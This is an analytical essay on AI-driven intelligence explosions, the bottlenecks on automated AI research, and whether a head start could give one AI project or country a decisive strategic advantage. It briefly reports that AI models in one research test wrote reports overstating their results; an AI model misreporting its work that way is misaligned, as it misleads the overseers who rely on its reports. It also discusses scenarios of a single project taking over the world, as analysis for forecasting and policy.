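AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests use chips. Millions of AI researchers with no more chips than before might have many more ideas than they could test.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that each experiment needs, and that developers can often extrapolate from small trials. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment started and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could spend more time on prompts and software tools, which take little compute to test.

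Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps less if experiments also have to get bigger. As developers build more powerful systems, they may learn little from small trials about how those systems behave. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu which suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Greater efficiency doesn't solve this, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Nobody has enough data to know whether experiments must grow in this way. The possible need for larger experiments is the most serious of the bottlenecks, because it would remain even if AI did every part of the work.

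Training data might also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers have got round this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their attempts succeed. Much of AI research offers the same quick feedback, because an AI can make a change and see whether it helps, whereas in biology it would have to wait for the results of laboratory experiments.

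### How short a generation can get

A large training run can take three months or more, and a new system can't help with research until it has finished training. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can use ten times as much effective compute and still finish in a third of the time. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs can fit into 20 months, because 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on never adds up to more than 20. However, a developer that uses some of its gains to shorten runs has less left for improving the system, so this works only if r is high enough to allow both.

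In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, shows that the result depends heavily on how those times shrink. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, and when r is above 1 they give infinite ability by a definite date. In practice, AI improves in steps, as each new system replaces the last. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however large each step is.

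Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, no matter how much each generation gains.

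Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite ability. The theorem is useful because it shows that a minimum time per generation could end the acceleration long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. Suppose each generation doubles a system's ability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. With no minimum, ability would become infinite after 30 months. If no generation can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after about 26 months. Ability then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until something else stops the growth.

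The acceleration in this example is temporary, but growth remains much faster than before, as it did after the arrival of farming and industry in Hanson's account of economic history. Ord thinks it quite plausible that AI will follow this course, with its ability eventually levelling off. He expects a minimum generation time because the quickest improvements, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

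Ord's results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise while it is happening. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, and keeps rising in equal steps, growth is superexponential but never becomes infinite. A few months of data would not be enough to distinguish this from a more explosive course. Ord suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times. He also points out that progress can be dangerously fast without accelerating, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

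### Work that AI can't yet do

By Amdahl's law, the steps that nobody can speed up eventually limit the speed of the whole job. Eth and Davidson reply that people would move to whatever work was left. If AI did 95% of the tasks, all the human researchers could work on the remaining 5%, giving each of those tasks 20 times as much human effort as before. This would speed up tasks that benefit from more people, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish.

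Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and three economists in which automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Economists have also tested these growth models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and the models may not hold for a workforce that multiplies a hundredfold.

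### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate over a long period, and that people who expect one have given too little support for so strong a claim. His reasons for doubt include that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources run out. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

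This is strong evidence that research gets harder, but the model already accounts for that through β. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is only about four doublings, while chips doubled about twenty times in the same period. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is about 5 for the chips used in AI, but they measured research by spending, and much of that went to equipment that extra AI researchers would not supply.

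Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. But whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

Defenders of an explosion have the same problem. The A in their equations usually stands for efficiency, so growth in A yields more AI labour but not necessarily more intelligent AI. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". A laboratory could have billions of AI researchers and still be unable to make some discovery. Thorstad's demand for evidence is therefore most persuasive against the claim that r above 1 would lead to AI that outdoes people at everything.

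### Tests of AI as a researcher

The model starts with AI that can do all the research. Current systems can't, but they do a rapidly growing share of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of research and development work at Anthropic without close human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI also proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

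*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The AI models tested had never seen this method, and they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. The test sets a high standard, since most human attempts to invent a training method would probably also fall short of a published success. It also used only one method for comparison.

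Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each paper. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors, who graded the output, rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the study tests the open-ended part of research, which most benchmarks leave out.

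Many researchers expected this pattern. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which fits the overstated reports in Owen and Bye's test. However, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

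Results on well-defined tasks are much stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. On 20 November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Growth in time horizons has accelerated, from doubling about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025 to about every 3.6 months now.

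Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January version of the test, and estimated the times for the rest. Ord adds that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

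Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that everyday work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI succeeds only on much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. This is a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as forecasts of which research projects AI will be able to finish. But the real tasks AI could complete were still getting longer, and a developer can speed up its research a lot by giving AI the parts that are easy to check.

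### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about actual acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main figure, that scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

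*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

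Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so if the employees were right, something other than their speed must limit the company. Chips for experiments are an obvious candidate. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would significantly hold back further progress, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, so the 12-fold figure may be too high.

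A doubled pace could be the early stage of an accelerating loop, but it could also be a single jump caused by better assistants. The best sign of a loop is that AI's contribution grew during the year, though the loop has not yet closed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Chan and colleagues likewise think that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

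### Forecasts

Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Naam's data suggest that forecasters who extrapolated from benchmarks expected too much of AI in everyday research.

Opinion also varies with where people work. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. The companies' researchers have better information because they see unreleased systems, but their employers also profit from high expectations. The sample was small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part,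 and the interviews took place a year before METR's study of Anthropic.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results would put AI that fully automates its own development less than a year away. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend in time horizons and project that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take people several months. They think full automation within a few years is a serious possibility.

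Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects this to take longer. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce, before 2029, AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

In 2025, Eth and Davidson gave a 30% to 60% chance that an explosion would follow if AI could do all AI research, the supply of chips stayed fixed, and people didn't intervene. Their forecast has no date and leaves out the chance that AI won't reach that stage soon, so it can't be compared directly with Erdil's 20%. Someone who accepted their range and thought AI had an even chance of reaching that stage in time for an explosion before 2029 would put the overall chance at 15% to 30%.

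## What a head start is worth when every project has the same advantages

Suppose all software shares the digital advantages, as Hanson says. Every project can copy and edit its AI equally well, runs it on the same kinds of chips, and improves it according to the same growth law. The only difference is that one project started three months before the next. Hanson's conclusion that neither will gain on the other follows for only one kind of growth.

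### One lag, three outcomes

In 2014 Grace asked her reading group why people expect reinvested money to grow steadily but expect intelligence to explode. The type of growth can also affect whether a leader's advantage over a rival increases. If two savers start with $1,000 and $2,000 at the same fixed interest rate, the second will always have twice as much as the first. If the bank pays a higher rate on larger balances, the second will come to have more than twice as much, even though both savers have the same terms.

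For AI projects, let A(t) be the leader's ability at time t, and suppose the follower takes the same path but is a time L behind. The follower's ability today is then what the leader's was L ago, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

A(t) / A(t − L)

If the follower is three months behind, the ratio between the projects is the factor by which the leader has grown in the last three months. Under steady exponential growth, that ratio stays constant. If growth slows, the ratio shrinks, and it approaches 1 if the growth rate falls to zero. Under superexponential growth, the ratio keeps rising, although the follower is never more than three months behind.

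A fixed ratio can still be a large one. The figures here and in the tables that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Ability doubles every | A three-month lead is worth | Lead needed to be ten times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| year | 1.19 times | 3.3 years |
| month | 8 times | 3.3 months |
| week | about 8,000 times | 23 days |

If the leader went from doubling every year to doubling every month, and the follower made the same change three months later, the ratio between them would rise from 1.19 to 8 in those three months and then stay there, but the follower would still be three months behind.

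As an example of slowing growth, suppose each project gains as much ability every year as it started with. A project with a three-month lead has 1.25 times the follower's ability when the follower starts, but only 1.02 times ten years later.

A simple law for superexponential growth is dA/dt = A², where A is ability, starting at 1, and t is time in years. Under this law, the leader's relative growth rate rises in proportion to its ability, and the solution is A = 1/(1 − t).

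| Time (years) | Leader's ability | Ability of a follower three months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

The equation gives infinite ability after a year, so it must stop applying before then. It also predicts much faster acceleration than most estimates for AI research. With the milder acceleration that Chan and colleagues project, a three-month lead would give a project about 1.6 times its rivals' ability at first and 14 times after 17 months.

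So a lead could still grow even if every project has the same advantages. Hanson argues that shared feedback keeps the ratio between projects constant. That holds for steady growth, but if the feedback makes growth accelerate, the project that started first benefits from it first.

### When the acceleration ends

How long the lead lasts depends on what comes after the acceleration. If each generation takes some minimum time, so that every project doubles its ability once a month, a project with a three-month lead stays 8 times as capable as the follower. If all projects reach the same limit on ability, the follower gets there three months after the leader and the gap disappears.

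Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries that adopt AI late. In its central case, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully, and poorer ones follow the same course ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption. If growth then stays high everywhere, the gap stops changing. If the boost from AI fades, it fades first in the rich countries, so the poorer ones grow faster for a while and close the gap.

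History gives some reason to worry that the gap could take a long time to close. Two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, income per person in Britain is about 25 times Mali's, up from about five times in 1800. This is weak evidence about AI developers, however. Poor countries adopt machines late partly because the machines are expensive and local wages are low, whereas rival laboratories already have chips and skilled staff.

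### Lags between rivals in the past

Bostrom compared the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff. According to Hanson's review, Bostrom expected lags between AI projects to be like the years and decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. If two projects were four years apart, the leader would finish a fast takeoff of a few days, or a moderate one of a year or two, before the other had begun. If the takeoff lasted several decades, the two would overlap for most of it.

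According to a chapter summary on the blog Productivity Readers, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom expected acceleration after crossover, so he thought the leader was more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". The summary also suggests that reaching strong superintelligence a few months early could be enough to gain that advantage.

The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much growth fits into the lag, because growth may be concentrated in a short part of the takeoff. A three-year takeoff might have most of its growth in the last two months, in which case a three-month lead would matter a great deal. Lags in AI may also be shorter than the historical ones. Many countries that built a nuclear bomb decades after the United States had not been trying to build one in 1945, while several AI developers are now pursuing much the same technology.

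Even a long lead in one technology may not be decisive. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it.

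### Followers that copy

So far the follower has repeated the leader's work without learning anything from it. At the other extreme is a follower that does no research and only copies. Suppose it closes the gap at a rate d:

dF/dt = d × (A − F)

Here F is the follower's ability. If d is 1 a year and the leader stands still, the follower closes 63% of the gap in the first year. If the leader grows at a rate g instead, the follower falls behind until the gap is large enough for copying to make it grow at the same rate. It then settles at a fixed share of the leader's ability:

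F / A = d / (d + g)

| Leader's growth rate (g) | Leader doubles every | Copying rate (d) | Follower's share of leader's ability | Follower's lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 17 months | 1 a year | 67% | 10 months |
| 10 a year | 25 days | 1 a year | 9% | 3 months |
| 10 a year | 25 days | 20 a year | 67% | 15 days |

In the second row, the leader speeds up twentyfold while copying stays as slow as before, so the follower drops from two-thirds of the leader's ability to less than a tenth. In the third row, copying also speeds up twentyfold, and the follower again has two-thirds of the leader's ability. How close the follower stays therefore depends on how fast copying is relative to the leader's progress.

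A real follower would also do its own research. If each project's research makes it grow at the same steady rate, a follower that also copies the leader eventually catches up completely, however high that rate is. Under the accelerating law dA/dt = A², the follower gains on the leader only while the growth rate from its own research is below the copying rate. After that, the gap widens despite the copying.

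Copying takes time even when nobody keeps secrets. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that others need time and effort to use a published idea, so whoever thought of it may have an effective monopoly for a while. He also notes that firms do original research partly to build the skill they need to keep up with other firms' research. A follower that gave up its own research to copy others might therefore get worse at copying.

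### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that projects that copy the leader won't keep up. He accepted Christiano's description of the AI transition as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If change becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years could be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

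He expected such leads to last because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also thought the leader would not need to produce more ideas than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published and add its own secret discoveries. It would then know more than any rival even if most new ideas came from elsewhere. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

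Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If rivals would need three years to rediscover a project's secret ideas, and everyone then starts to innovate ten times as fast, the rivals will need less than four months. He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart.

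Public research shortens the leader's head start further because it helps every project equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use, the leader's progress pulls slightly further ahead of a rival's, but the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be far enough ahead.

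The correction is right about time, but a shorter lag doesn't necessarily make the follower safer. In the first two rows of the copying table, the follower's lag falls from ten months to three, while the leader goes from 1.5 times the follower's ability to 11 times. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate the world should depend on the lead in ideas, and he agreed that a better model might work that way. But if nearly everything both projects know is public, the lead in ideas is also small relative to what they know.

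### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applies the growth argument to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. Davidson thinks this would make growth superexponential, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. A country far enough ahead could then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

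He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same for every country. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and steady growth at equal rates would keep it so. This equation makes the larger economy infinite at some date. Halfway to that date, it would be 15 times as large as the smaller one, and nine-tenths of the way there it would be 71 times as large.

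Davidson argues that countries that trade freely share what makes them grow, so they behave more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

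A bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to become much larger than the rest of the world. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc with 51% would have to grow a hundredfold before it was five times as large as the rest of the world. One with 70% would be 14 times as large as the rest after growing only tenfold.

This condition also means that part of Hanson's argument still holds. The project he imagines starts with a tiny fraction of the world's ability to improve software. If everyone else shares discoveries, accelerating growth favours them, and the small project falls further behind. But if the others work separately, each is a smaller competitor, and the largest project can pull away from them all. The outcome depends on how much rivals share with one another and how much the leader keeps secret.

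No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and it could avoid much of the loss by reducing trade gradually. If economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader might think lasting dominance was worth a short period of slower growth.

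Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. It has long helped China and other countries catch up, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Davidson also expects AI to be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. That country's companies would compete to sell AI services abroad. For example, German factories might soon be building robots with instructions from American AI systems. To stop this, the leading country's government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer.

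Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. If 51 people out of a hundred can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together, and that a national government could stop its own regions from breaking away. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

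### Does copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying. He argued that if a country were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do today to reverse-engineer its products. By the time they succeeded, the products would be obsolete. Like Bostrom, he expected fewer secrets to leak once AI systems had replaced the people who knew them.

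Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, because both are design work and whoever copies starts with more clues. But he was assuming that the two sides had similar AI, whereas Kokotajlo was imagining that one had superintelligence months before the other. Davidson accepted that this could make a large difference. He estimated that in a very rapid software explosion, a six-month lead might be worth having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. Copying might well be too slow to close such a gap.

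They still disagreed about what happens after the software explosion. Davidson thought software progress might level off, giving followers equally good AI while the leader was still years away from transforming its factories. Companies such as ASML could also demand a large share of the profits, because they could wait six months and deal with the second AI developer instead. Kokotajlo expected factories to change much sooner and thought a superintelligent system could get around an uncooperative supplier. If it couldn't, the six-month lead would be worth much less, since the leader would spend it negotiating or rebuilding machines that already exist elsewhere.

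Competition within the leading country matters too. If two American projects were equally advanced, both would want foreign customers, and a German company could buy AI nearly as good as any American company's. If there were only one project, it could refuse to help customers copy its technology. Copiers might therefore keep up with two leading projects but fall behind a single one, even though the software has the same traits in both cases.

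### One company against the world

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson considers a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and buying most of the world's AI chips. Then, before a rival caught up in AI, it would have to acquire more machines, factories and other physical capital than the rest of the world.

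The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that had $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that within nine months, reaching $512 trillion. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to overtake the rest of the world. He later added that capital might double much sooner after a software explosion, because the AI would be far more capable.

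Davidson considers this outcome unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse deals that would help others copy it. However, its government would have strong reasons to intervene as the company gained industrial and potentially military power. The arithmetic also shows that a lead of a few months in software alone might give the company an enormous advantage in research ability but end before it had built enough factories.

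### When early leads last

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, tests many combinations of these assumptions. It models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, whose AI can fully replace human workers. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have.

Copying narrows the gap in quality between projects, while AI that improves AI can widen it. If copying has the stronger effect, the gap shrinks, for example by half every five years, but if self-improvement does, the gap grows faster the larger it gets.

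Sytsma also finds that a lead can grow without self-improving AI. Using AI more widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. With plentiful hardware and quick investment, an initial lead grows if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Here β measures how much wider use improves quality, and ρ how much better quality increases use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. If both gaps would close at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, which makes the left-hand side 0.09, but fades if both are 0.1, which makes it 0.01.

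Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader an initial advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start was. But a longer head start made the eventual gap larger. With quick investment, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46% for a three-month advantage to 62% for a two-year one. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included self-reinforcing improvement in AI.

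These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values chosen for the model. Sytsma drew the self-reinforcement parameter evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing AI by assumption. The top of the range also assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from automated research after rivals have copied what they can. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo is about the size of that fraction. Sytsma notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a large size instead of growing forever.

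A follower's options depend on why it is falling behind. Once the leader was five times as rich, Sytsma let the follower take measures to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion. Medium-strength measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 6% of the runs with it. Stronger measures raised these figures to 93% and 12%. Against self-reinforcing AI, even the strongest measures worked only about a quarter of the time when the follower acted early, and less often the longer it waited.

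## How evenly the advantages are spread among AI developers today

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast followers would copy a future leader. Researchers can measure how far followers are behind in the models that companies have already released. They can use those measurements to test Hanson's premise that rivals' software can soon do whatever one project's software can do.

### The leading companies

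Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had set a record of 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equalled about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Epoch AI found it roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

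Anthropic's clear lead on this index had lasted eight days. OpenAI can't have built its model in response, because training alone takes much longer than that. The model must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. Eight days is therefore only the gap between two release dates, and we can infer little from it about how fast OpenAI could copy a discovery it hadn't made.

Who leads also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at its highest effort setting on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders are tied at 62 one setting lower. OpenAI says its Astra model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's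 score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113.

Google was ahead on some tasks too. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a benchmark of business workflows, against 51.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The same article reports a much larger gap in robotics, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Anthropic's previous model. Companies whose models have similar average scores can still be far apart on one skill, and that gap can open in a single release.

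AI models now hold the lead for less time than they used to. GPT-4 topped the capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Hanson would expect this in an industry where no one gets far ahead. But leads could also be shorter only because companies release models more often, in smaller steps.

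Meta is one of the slower companies. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the index in April 2026, about two months after the first models to reach that level in Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, were released on 5 February. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the true lag could easily be a few months longer, or zero.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own chips. Some developers publish their weights, and most of the best open-weight models come from China. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

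To measure how far behind an open-weight model is, researchers usually count back to the day a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI does this with the capabilities index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity version of that index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted trends to METR's time horizons, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

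| Follower | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | Capabilities index, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | Capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | Time horizons, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open) | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
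| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open) | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Best Chinese models, open or closed | Capabilities index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The lags range from three to seven months, apart from the early Chinese ones. Lags used to be longer. In November 2024, TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported an Epoch AI estimate of a lag of about a year.

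Open models lag further behind on some skills than on general tests. Besides cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months. This may be because followers concentrate on the skills that popular benchmarks measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against measuring every model with one fixed set of tests, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. They write that DeepSeek's R1 seemed to close the gap in January 2025 but nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of mid-2026 could do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune.

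*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Counting back from the follower's score gives only the first, and the two can differ widely. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, and Raschka puts it 71 days behind the first closed model with its score. But according to TIME, matching the first version of GPT-4 had taken about 16 months. Some of the difference arises because the two figures come from different tests. Judging whether a leader could run away from the rest requires the second measure, which for today's best model is still a forecast.

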